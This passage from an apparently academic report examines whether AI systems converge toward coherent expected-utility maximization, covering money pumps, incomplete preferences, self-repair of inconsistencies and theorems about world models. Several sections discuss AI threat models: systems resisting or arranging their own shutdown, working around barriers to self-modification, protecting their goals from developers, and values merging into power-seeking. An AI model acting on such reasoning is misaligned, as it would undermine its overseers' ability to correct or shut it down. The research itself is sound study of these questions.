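3. Take the album in exchange for the egg and stop, or go on.
4. Keep the egg for nothing, or swap it for the album and pay $1.

At step 4 the agent might choose either option. If it continued past step 3, it could end up with the album minus $1 and could not get anything it prefers to the album, so it would take the album at step 3. At step 2 it then has a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again it might choose either. If it continued past step 1, it could end up with the egg minus $2 and could not get anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it takes the egg minus $1 at step 1, paying $1 for an egg that it could have kept for nothing.

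Thornley's rule defeats this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg will never pay $2 for it, and one that has refused the album will not later take the album and pay $1. It can therefore go on safely and finish with either the egg or the album without paying anything. The disagreement is therefore about separability. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and sunk costs may well be irrelevant to that. But the convergence argument is about what optimization pressure will produce, and that pressure favours good results however the agent reaches them, including by remembering which offers it has refused.

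Completeness also matters because Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity assumes it. Someone might be unable to taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, but prefer three to one. If they care only about taste, they are indifferent between the amounts they can't tell apart, so their preferences are intransitive. Gustafsson's money pumps against cycles of this kind, like those against the professor's, work without completeness. But transitivity also fails when an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, but cannot compare X with Z. To rule out that case, Gustafsson relies on his argument for completeness.

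### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gave the defence of gaps a formal basis. He calls an agent invulnerable if no pump can force it into a sure loss and its preferences never permit one. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent may follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless another plan it now finds acceptable was better at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, even under uncertainty, provided that its preferences contain no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. The preferences can still have gaps.

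Petersen uses "trammelling" to describe repeated choices gradually filling the gaps in an agent's preferences, so that it ends up behaving as if they were complete. He argues that this doesn't occur if the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so picking B doesn't reveal a preference for B. Some trammelling can occur when the agent meets options it had never conceived of, but Petersen proved that it is limited when the options fall into separate classes and the agent can compare options within a class but not between classes. The agent then remains free to choose any class's best option. For example, it can still choose either the best egg or the best album, however many of each turn up.

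In the discussion under Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent in effect picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences matching that plan. Petersen replied that several plans were acceptable beforehand and that this is what an incomplete preference means. Both descriptions fit the same agent. In a single run, it may look as if it is maximizing one utility function, but repeated runs from the same start would reveal the gap in its preferences.

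The difference matters for Thornley's proposal to train AI systems that lack preferences between being shut down sooner and later, so that they will not spend resources on controlling their shutdown. A system that settled on one shutdown time at the start and then defended it would defeat this purpose. Petersen answered that the proposal includes further requirements to prevent this. Whether a capable agent would choose to complete its own preferences is a separate question from whether traders can exploit it.

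### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone operates it. Bales uses this point against the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. An exploiter would have to know the system's preferences, want to use them against it and have the right goods to trade. Someone in that position could usually find an easier method, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Developers who work on consistency also have less time to teach the system about finance.

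Bales illustrates this with company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, which is the same cyclic pattern as the professor's. Many boards still vote by majority, presumably because such cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

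This objection is strong against elaborate schemes such as the four-step pump, but weaker against waste that needs no exploiter. Yudkowsky notes that the lost penny can stand for time, which nobody else gains when an agent goes in circles. Bales accepts that pressure probably brings AI systems closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious danger, but he does not claim that it brings them very close. If he is right, the pumps establish at most that pressure moves AI systems toward expected utility maximization, not how close they get.

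### Committees

Wentworth proposed a positive theory of agents with gaps in 2019. He described them as committees of subagents, each of which has a utility function of its own. In the case of the egg and the album, two members are enough:

| | A+ (egg and $100) | A (egg) | B (album) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both members of a committee prefer A+ to A, but one ranks B above A+ and the other ranks B below A. If each member can veto any trade, the committee will trade A for A+ but will never trade either for B, or B for either. Nobody can lead it from A+ through B to A, and it never chooses an option when every member prefers another available one.

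No single utility function over the three goods produces this behaviour. The committee keeps A+ when offered B, and keeps B when offered A+, so the function would have to assign both the same number. By the same reasoning, A and B would have to get the same number. A+ and A would then be equal too, but the committee always trades A for A+. The good it ends up with depends on the one it started with. According to Wentworth, the usual theorems don't allow for this dependence on history because they assume an agent without any relevant internal state.

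Neither Wentworth's committee nor Petersen's agent can lose the $100, but the two can act differently even when they have the same preferences. A committee with vetoes stays where it is whenever its members disagree. Petersen's agent may exchange A+ for B, as long as it does not then exchange B for A.

Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, provides an exact mathematical counterpart to the committee. He removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility and showed that a convex set of expected utilities then represents the preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set agrees. "Convex" means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members. Giving Member 1 a weight of w and Member 2 a weight of 1 − w produces these averages:

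A+: 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w
A: 2w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + w
B: 1w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

A+ beats A by 1 at every weight w. A+ beats B only if w is above 1/3, and A beats B only if w is above 2/3, so neither comparison with B is unanimous. In Nau's general result, the utilities may depend on the state of the world. He needed a stronger axiom to get a set of ordinary pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function.

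So the wider class has an exact definition, and ordinary expected utility maximizers are the committees with one member. The class is crisp in this report's sense if the definition specifies the decision rule as well as the preferences. Nobody has settled which rule is right for choices under risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the left box also contains a dollar either way. Each box gives an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left box adds a dollar to whichever it holds. However the coin landed, though, the agent would be comparing an egg with an album, and it can't rank those even when a dollar is added to one of them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, show that two plausible principles conflict here. One requires the agent to prefer the left box, and the other permits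 it not to. They argue for preferring the left box.

The wider class is also less informative. Each new member who disagrees with the others removes some of the committee's preferences, and a committee whose members disagree about everything has none left. Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty in reply to Thornley, saying that a rock escapes the complete class theorem too, since it has no preferences. An exact definition can therefore include systems that nobody would call agents. The definition would still be sharp, but an engineer who knew that a system met it would know little about the system without also knowing how much its members agreed on. Even a committee that agrees on a lot need not have the single stable goal that some versions of the convergence argument predict.

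### From a utility function to an agent

Even if pressure did produce complete preferences, the third premise of the convergence argument would still need to show that a system with a utility function is an agent, and Shah's objection applies to this step. A robot that only twitches can be described as maximizing a utility function. The function assigns 1 to every history in which each twitch is the one the robot's program produces at that point, and 0 to every other history. The robot maximizes this function in every environment, including ones it will never encounter. If the twitches are truly random, the robot maximizes a function that assigns the same utility to all histories, because every twitch is then equally good.

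The professor's choices can be excused the same way, since the professor may value "contract A after three swaps" at more than $60 above "contract A from the start". Bales gives a similar case, in which someone pays a penny at each step to go from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple. If the utilities of these items change over time, this person is maximizing utility throughout. If outcomes are described in enough detail, no behaviour counts as a violation, so avoiding dominated strategies places no constraint on an agent.

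Gustafsson blocks such redescriptions with the principle that two outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it does require indifference between A minus a dollar and "A minus a dollar when one could have kept A". This helps to say how agents ought to choose, but a prediction about AI systems needs evidence about what those systems actually care about, which a principle of rationality doesn't provide.

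Wentworth replies that the theorems have content if an observer first picks out a resource, meaning something the system can use for many purposes, such as money or energy, and then asks whether the system wastes it. In Yudkowsky's essay, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. An administrator who paid for the transplant and refused the machine could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. No utility function that counts only lives makes that choice optimal. Similarly, the twitching robot wastes its battery by any measure that concerns something outside its own movements. Wentworth expects the theorems to yield testable predictions even about how *E. coli* uses energy to search for food.

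A related way to keep the claim that a system has a utility function from being trivial is to count only results that are distant in time or space. Almost any sequence of actions can be optimal if utility depends directly on each action as it happens, but if it depends only on the state of the world a year later, the actions have to work together to bring about a good outcome.

Shah accepts that the theorems have content once someone adds such assumptions, but he objects that the abstract case for AI risk left them out and moved straight from "intelligent" to "goal-directed". In their exchange, he and Wentworth largely agreed on this. A biologist can easily say what a bacterium's resources are, but to support the claim that an AI system nobody has built yet will care about distant results, we need facts about how people will train and use it. Bales suggests that those facts, once known, may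 be more useful for predicting the system than the expected utility model.

Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues define a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function helps predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse in a grid scores high if it heads steadily for the cheese and low if it wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this definition is still too permissive. If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. If all paths lead into a black hole, random movement is a perfect strategy for reaching it.

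Some of these cases are more damaging than others. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours tie. But a tie at zero means that no goal is attributed to anything, which seems right for a mouse without cheese. Whether the same proof covers the black hole depends on how an investigator formalizes the mouse's choices. Everitt and colleagues use another method. They first estimate what a system can do, then measure how fully it uses that ability for the task, which would help to separate a lack of motivation from a lack of ability.

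The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals would lead to the same run. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion is stronger than the example supports, since an experimenter could replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still runs. But each experiment distinguishes only between the goals someone has thought to compare, and the mouse's behavior so far will still fit many utility functions that predict different behavior in the next maze.

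## Whether a capable system would repair its own inconsistencies

If a capable agent noticed that its preferences were leading it in circles and could change them, the optimization pressure would come from the agent itself. This version of the convergence argument doesn't depend on rivals or on developers who happen to test for the right flaw.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend, among other things, to improve themselves and to behave roughly like an economist's rational agent, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

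The argument starts with a system that has a goal, such as winning chess games, and can predict the effects of its actions. One thing it could change is its own program. Adopting a better algorithm today would improve every later game, so self-improvement is very valuable. It is also risky, because a change that accidentally altered the goal would do damage for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything and to make its goals explicit. If it is supposed to play both chess and checkers, it must also decide how much weight to give each, which a utility function would specify.

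In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro compares this process with markets and evolution. Competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are already exploiting, whereas a system that examines its own design can look for weaknesses nobody has found yet. He concludes that such a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if this doesn't take too many resources. He also expects it to work around any barriers to self-modification, perhaps by building another system to run the modified program.

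Omohundro cites people's desire for self-improvement as evidence that advanced AI systems would want to improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that people who lack this desire should then count as evidence against his claim. The Puritan John Cotton thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan, and many people reject high-powered careers. Omohundro's argument therefore has to assume either that advanced AI systems will have different motives from such people, or that these people would acquire the desire if they became superintelligent. The first assumption is plausible for systems that developers train to finish difficult tasks, but it depends on their training and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

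### The force toward coherence

Omohundro's chess player has a goal from the start, whereas Grace considers creatures whose preferences conflict. She uses them to answer Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace argues that a creature's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both couples are behaving the same way for now, but the second will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

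Grace also imagines an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Perhaps the program's goal is to agree to things, in which case it has done well. But if its goal is for the owner to have both a good membership and money, it has reason to change how it weighs one against the other.

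Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin. The creature will also waste less. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing earlier work, and would achieve more under any one of them. Grace therefore thinks that becoming more coherent usually makes a creature more goal-directed, at least if it already has something like preferences.

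Nobody knows how strong this force is. AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold for an entity to reform itself: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its own preferences. People often fail to meet at least one of these. Grace notes that they still violate the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years. An AI system with access to its own program might be able to change its preferences far more easily than a person can.

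### Three repairs for one cycle

Suppose that an agent meets all these conditions. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it decides to remove the cycle by reversing one preference. It has three ways to do this:

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each repair keeps two of the original three preferences and puts a different option first, and nothing in the original cycle favours one repair over another. The agent may reverse whichever preference it happens to examine first, or whichever its program makes easiest to change. Its new preferences will be complete and transitive, which is an exactly defined class, but which preferences in that class it ends up with is accidental. Someone who knew that the agent would repair itself still couldn't tell whether it would bring about A, B or C when all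 three were available.

More information can make the outcome less arbitrary. If the agent would pay $50 for A over B, $50 for B over C, but only $5 for C over A, the natural repair is to reverse the weakest preference, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Grace's ball buyer is also easy to predict, because every price between ten and fifteen is close to its starting prices. The arbitrary choice of which preference to revise matters most when the conflicting preferences are about equally strong and concern very different outcomes.

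The agent could also give up its preference for C over A without adopting the opposite one. It would then prefer A to B and B to C, but would not rank A against C. If the agent also follows Petersen's rule for choosing plans, this repair stops the waste without making it an expected utility maximizer.

### Whether the agent should want to reform

Grace also doubts that an incoherent creature has reason, by its own standards, to become more coherent. A traveller who pays for taxis in a circle considers each ride worth $50, and so could infer that losing $150 is no worse than taking three worthwhile rides, even though an outsider sees only the loss. The traveller's preference for keeping money is a reason to become more coherent, but their other preferences favour going around the circle again.

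A simpler inconsistency makes the problem more general. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then $1 is as good to them as $2, since each is worth one apple. If they value apples at these rates however much money they have, similar steps make any sum as good as any other. By these valuations, losing money leaves them no worse off, and they have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

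Real creatures seldom follow such chains to the end. A person who notices the two prices will usually trust the judgment that $2 is better than $1 and revise the price of apples, because money is useful for many other purposes. Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often do want to reform in practice. That seems right for people, but it depends on some preferences having more authority than others, and an AI system's preferences might not be ranked in the same way. The difficulty mostly disappears if the pressure comes from developers, because they want to keep their money and can change the system whether or not it treats the inconsistency as a problem.

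### Committing to fill the gaps

The couple arguing in the car will not fall for a money pump, but they could do better by agreeing to climb the mountain this week and swim next week. Wentworth had earlier modelled agents with incomplete preferences as committees with vetoes. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), he and David Lorell argued similarly that such an agent gains by committing itself to trades that make its preferences complete.

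In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares describes a market of two people, Alice and Bob, that receives two offers. Under one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each would veto the offer that leaves them with less. If they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than they started with. Soares argues that sufficiently smart participants would find some way to get this gain. Wentworth replies that many real systems, including bacteria and financial markets, don't do this.

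The same thing can happen inside one agent. Suppose that an agent collects eggs and albums and prefers one plan to another if it expects more of one good and no less of the other. Otherwise it cannot compare the plans. A fair coin will decide which of two offers it receives: ten albums for an egg, or ten eggs for an album. If it decides only after seeing the offer, it cannot rank accepting against refusing, and it may refuse either way. But if it commits in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, its expected gain in eggs is

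0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

and its expected gain in albums is the same. By its own lights, this commitment is better than always refusing.

When many offers are possible, the agent does best to apply one exchange rate to all of them. Otherwise it might sell an egg for two albums in one trade and buy an egg for five in another. An agent that applies a single rate behaves as if its preferences were complete, but its original preferences do not determine the rate. Both offers above are acceptable at any rate between a tenth of an album and ten albums per egg, so the agent has even more possible endpoints than the one with the cycle. Soares accepts that, similarly, the utility functions of a group's members do not determine how to divide a gain. He thinks the members also need some idea of what counts as fair.

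Thornley answers that agents don't need to fill the gaps in their preferences if they never take an option worse than one they have turned down. Wentworth objects that Thornley's examples allow only a few trades and that a larger world would offer more. The coin toss supports Wentworth to some extent. Thornley's rule would let the agent refuse whichever offer arrived, since it had turned down nothing better, and so miss the expected gain. Petersen's rule does better because it compares whole plans and excludes refusing both offers. It still lets the agent plan to accept whichever offer arrives, only the first, or only the second. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen adds that one agent with a gap in its preferences differs from several agents negotiating. Wentworth expects the single agent to make the same commitments as the group, but says he has not worked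 through the mathematics.

As a further safeguard, Thornley's plan for AI systems that don't resist shutdown has the system compare options separately for each shutdown time. Suppose a system would earn 10 if shut down early and 20 if shut down late, with even odds. It could pay 1 to cut the chance of early shutdown to one in ten. An expected utility maximizer would pay, because its expected earnings would rise from 15 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18. Thornley's system would refuse, because paying would leave it with 9 instead of 10 if shut down early and 19 instead of 20 if shut down late. The safeguard may be weaker against the trade that worries Wentworth, in which the system arranges an early shutdown only when early shutdown would go well. That could raise its average earnings at both shutdown times, even after the payment.

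In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds as a way to model what advanced AI will do. Bales distinguishes this from Thornley's question of whether such systems will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. The egg and album collector illustrates the distinction. Once the collector has committed to a rate, an observer can predict its trades by modeling its preferences as complete, even though they were incomplete when it chose the rate.

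### Broader values in place of narrow ones

None of the processes described so far would give an agent one simple goal, since a complete ranking can be as complicated as the preferences it replaced. In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests that an agent may arrive at such a goal by learning to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then lie whenever lying would increase welfare.

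Ngo worries that an AI system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources could come to treat all of them as forms of gaining power. The outcome depends on how the system balances simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving the values it already has. People, for example, seldom feel a need to systematize their taste in food. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because brains face tighter limits on size and data. Training can also narrow a value. If money is the only resource available in training, a system that valued resources in general may end up valuing only money.

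Even strong pressure toward simplicity would not determine a system's final goal. In Ngo's examples, human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might merge into benevolence toward all agents, while human morality and obedience might merge into doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. A system that started with all three values could end up with either goal.

One commenter objected that an agent which values several things for their own sake has no reason to replace them. It might use a broader value as a shortcut, but would keep checking that the shortcut still served the original values. Ngo replied that narrow values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, or even what counts as lying, and that highly capable minds will probably have ways to correct thoughts that don't make sense. This gives a mind good reason to resolve conflicts between its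 values, but it can do that without finding a single broader value. As another commenter suggested, it could add exceptions, such as "in this situation, honesty gives way to kindness". Chess experts likewise develop more detailed rules with more exceptions as they improve.

### When repair isn't worth it

A thorough search for inconsistencies can cost more than it saves. To confirm that its preferences among 1,000 options contain no cycle, a system might have to check almost all of the 499,500 pairs. At one cent per check, the search would cost nearly $5,000. If the only cycle it found had been losing $150 a year, the search would take about 33 years to pay for itself. A very fast system could check each pair for less money, but it would also have more options to compare.

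An agent's present values can also prevent repair. Omohundro expects systems to protect their utility functions, because a changed function would direct all their later behaviour toward something else. He allows a few exceptions, such as adopting a taste for revenge to make threats credible. But an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function to protect. If it protects each separate preference instead, the cycle remains. If it repairs the cycle first and then protects the result, it will preserve whichever ranking the repair happened to produce, and developers who dislike that ranking may find it hard to change.

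An agent can also stop the losses without changing its preferences. The traveller could keep all three preferences but refuse to pay for a ride back to a city they left the same day. This rule takes almost no effort to follow, and with it in place, the cycle gives them no further reason to change their preferences. A system that handled each inconsistency that caused losses this way could become very hard to exploit, even though its behaviour depended on a growing collection of local rules rather than one ranking of outcomes.

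## What strong performance forces a system to contain

Even a system that stops its losses with local rules needs information. The traveller, for instance, has to remember which city they left that day. More generally, several theorems show what a system must know or remember if it performs well on many tasks.

### Starting from selection

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes a research program to find results about what natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants to know what an agent's main parts are, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how the parts relate to the cells or circuits that make up the system.

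Wentworth counts coherence theorems as an early example, but they give only limited answers to these questions. The parts are a utility function and a probability distribution, and the inputs are bets that someone else has already defined. The only link to the physical system is that it behaves as if it had these parts. The theorems show that some strategies are worse than others, but the reader has to add the assumption that selection will remove the worse ones. Wentworth's program can also start from the selection process, or from a pattern in what it has produced. He notes, for instance, that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and asks whether this could become a general theorem.

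The oldest attempt to infer structure from performance is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof establishes much less than the usual summary, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The proof shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby interpret as a model. A rule that prescribes the same action in every state would qualify, so a heater that is always on could count as a model of the weather. Wentworth repaired the theorem, and his list *Some Existing Selection Theorems* includes the new version as the "Gooder Regulator Theorem".

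### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limit on its error.

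The agent is given a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. Goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent on any goal up to that depth. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 percent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 72 percent of the time. These assumptions concern only the agent's competence and don't require its preferences to satisfy any axioms.

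The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and its owner wants to find out how often a push opens it. The owner sets a goal that the robot can achieve in two ways:

- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times
- press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times

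The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it does best to press the button for the likelier result. If each push works 70 percent of the time, the probability that the door opens more than six times is 0.65, so the robot should press blue at r = 6. The probability that it opens at most seven times is 0.62, so the robot should press red at r = 7. An owner who sees a perfect robot switch from blue at r = 6 to red at r = 7 can infer that each push works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time.

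The answer is less precise for an imperfect robot. Pressing red at r = 6 would cut the robot's chance of success from 0.65 to 0.35, a shortfall of 46 percent. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can't make that mistake, but one with a failure rate of 0.5 could press the wrong button at r = 6 or r = 7.

More trials make the switching point more informative. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues proved that

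|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, this gives:

n = 10: √(0.5 / (9 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.25
n = 1,000: √(0.5 / (999 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.024

At a depth of 10, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which is of little use. At 1,000, it is within 0.025 of the true value. Rare events are harder to estimate. When P = 0.001, the error at a depth of 1,000 could be as large as 0.0015, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

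Savage's theorem also attributes beliefs to an agent, but those beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, so an agent that has not learned them cannot meet the assumptions of their result.

Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception, because they don't need a world model. A robot that has to open a door with its next push needs to know which of two pushes is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can narrow down any transition probability from the choices of a perfect agent of this kind.

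The researchers also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random movement through it. At every depth they tried, each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Yet the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In this small environment, good average performance on long goals was enough for the method to work.

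### Competence in patches

Under the formula, even a bad agent must have an excellent world model if it keeps the same failure rate on deep enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, a depth of about 9,000 gives the same error of 0.024. But few agents can keep any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. If an agent performs one step 1 percent less reliably than the best possible agent, its success rate on a goal that requires the step 100 times will be only about 37 percent of the best agent's (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

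*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem for agents whose actions are fully determined by the current state and goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some goal on which it fails more often than that. Among these agents, then, only optimal ones can meet a guarantee that covers every goal at every depth.

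Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need an accurate model of what happens when it logs in or submits the checkout form, and can be wrong about pages it never uses. Their method poses goals that depend on a single transition and checks the agent's choices. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

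With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 again, this is about 0.088 at a depth of 10, much better than the earlier formula's 0.25. At a depth of 1,000 it is 0.032, slightly worse than the earlier formula's 0.024, because the second term doesn't shrink as the depth grows. The investigator must already know the true probability, so the method can check an agent's knowledge but cannot extract facts the investigator lacks.

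If agents are competent at only some tasks, a system may have an accurate model of the transitions those tasks depend on, a rough model of others, and no model of the rest. Strong performance would then not divide systems clearly into those with world models and those without.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see everything that matters. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to both cases and replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret over a set of tasks.

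Nayebi turns each task into a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has a probability of 0.9, an agent that always bets on it succeeds 90 percent of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8w, so its regret, or relative shortfall, is 0.8w / 0.9 ≈ 0.89w. If its regret on such bets averages 0.05, it can bet wrongly no more than about 6 percent of the time. For an event with a probability of 0.55, the same regret allows wrong bets 27.5 percent of the time. Low regret therefore requires an agent to get clear cases right but allows many more errors when the odds are nearly even.

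When the agent sees every state, a set of such bets again yields an approximate world model. This model covers the effects of each action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

Hidden states make recovery harder. An agent that always bets correctly on rain reveals that it treats rain as more likely than not, but not whether it puts the chance at 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi proved that no number of such even bets can determine the agent's estimate in general. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds solves this problem. If it prefers the event to a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning but not to one with an 80 percent chance, its estimate lies between 70 and 80 percent.

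Nayebi's theorem about memory is perhaps the most useful for understanding real systems. Suppose two corridors look identical at the far end, but turning left leads out of one with probability 0.9 and out of the other with probability 0.1. An agent that doesn't remember which corridor it entered must bet the same way in both, so on average half its bets are wrong and its average regret is at least 0.89 / 2 ≈ 0.44. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

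*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. If success requires passing through the same state in two environments and acting differently there, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them at that point, though it can be the same if one action works in both. The paper also shows how to recover the environment's dynamics from memory, but only by assuming that the memory can predict the value of every action for a set of one-step test goals, which already contains most of the conclusion.

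Another of Nayebi's results, which bears on whether capable systems converge, concerns tasks that fall into separate blocks, such as navigation and trading. As average regret approaches zero, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within every block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't require a separate module for each block, since a single memory that mixes the blocks together could preserve all the distinctions. The result also depends on how often each block comes up. If trading makes up 1 percent of the tasks, an agent can have an average regret below 0.01 and still get every trade wrong.

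The other result is the closest these theorems come to establishing a sharply defined structure. If two agents have nearly zero regret on the same tasks, and neither remembers any distinction the tasks don't require, then their memories must match apart from labelling, so each agent's memory state can be worked out from the other's. But good performance alone doesn't remove unnecessary distinctions, since an agent that also remembered the colour of the carpet in each corridor would do just as well. For the two memories to match, something else has to penalize useless memory.

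What strong performance forces a system to contain depends on the tasks. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. This is another reason longer training can't replace more varied training.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem in another way. It keeps the worst-case failure rate but requires it to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Under that condition, an investigator can recover the transition probabilities even if the agent cannot tell any of the states apart.

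Cifuentes explains why this result is less impressive than it sounds. The test goals have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can move entirely at random and will eventually make the required number of attempts. It needs knowledge only to choose the first action. The goals also refer to the true hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, a perfect agent might need no model of the hidden world. Adding a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. Nayebi's version is weaker, since it yields predictions about observations and not the hidden dynamics, but it uses tasks whose results an agent could see.

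### What the theorems leave out

In all these theorems, someone gives the agent its goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with the older problems of planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because it starts with the goal, it cannot also show that the agent has a terminal goal, one it pursues for its own sake.

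A satellite navigation program needs an accurate map to find good routes to any address a driver enters, but it has no destination of its own. The theorems apply equally to an agent that simply follows instructions and to one that follows them to serve some further aim, since both make the same choices in the tests. The theorems therefore support part of the claim about crisp structure but provide no evidence for a crisp goal.

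The world model need not be a distinct part of the agent either. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. If a machine had a table listing the right button for every either-or goal, the owner of the door could recover the same probabilities with the same test, even though the table contains no probabilities and the machine never calculates one. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks by examining the networks, not by applying a theorem about performance.

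### Whether agent-like behaviour needs an agent-like design

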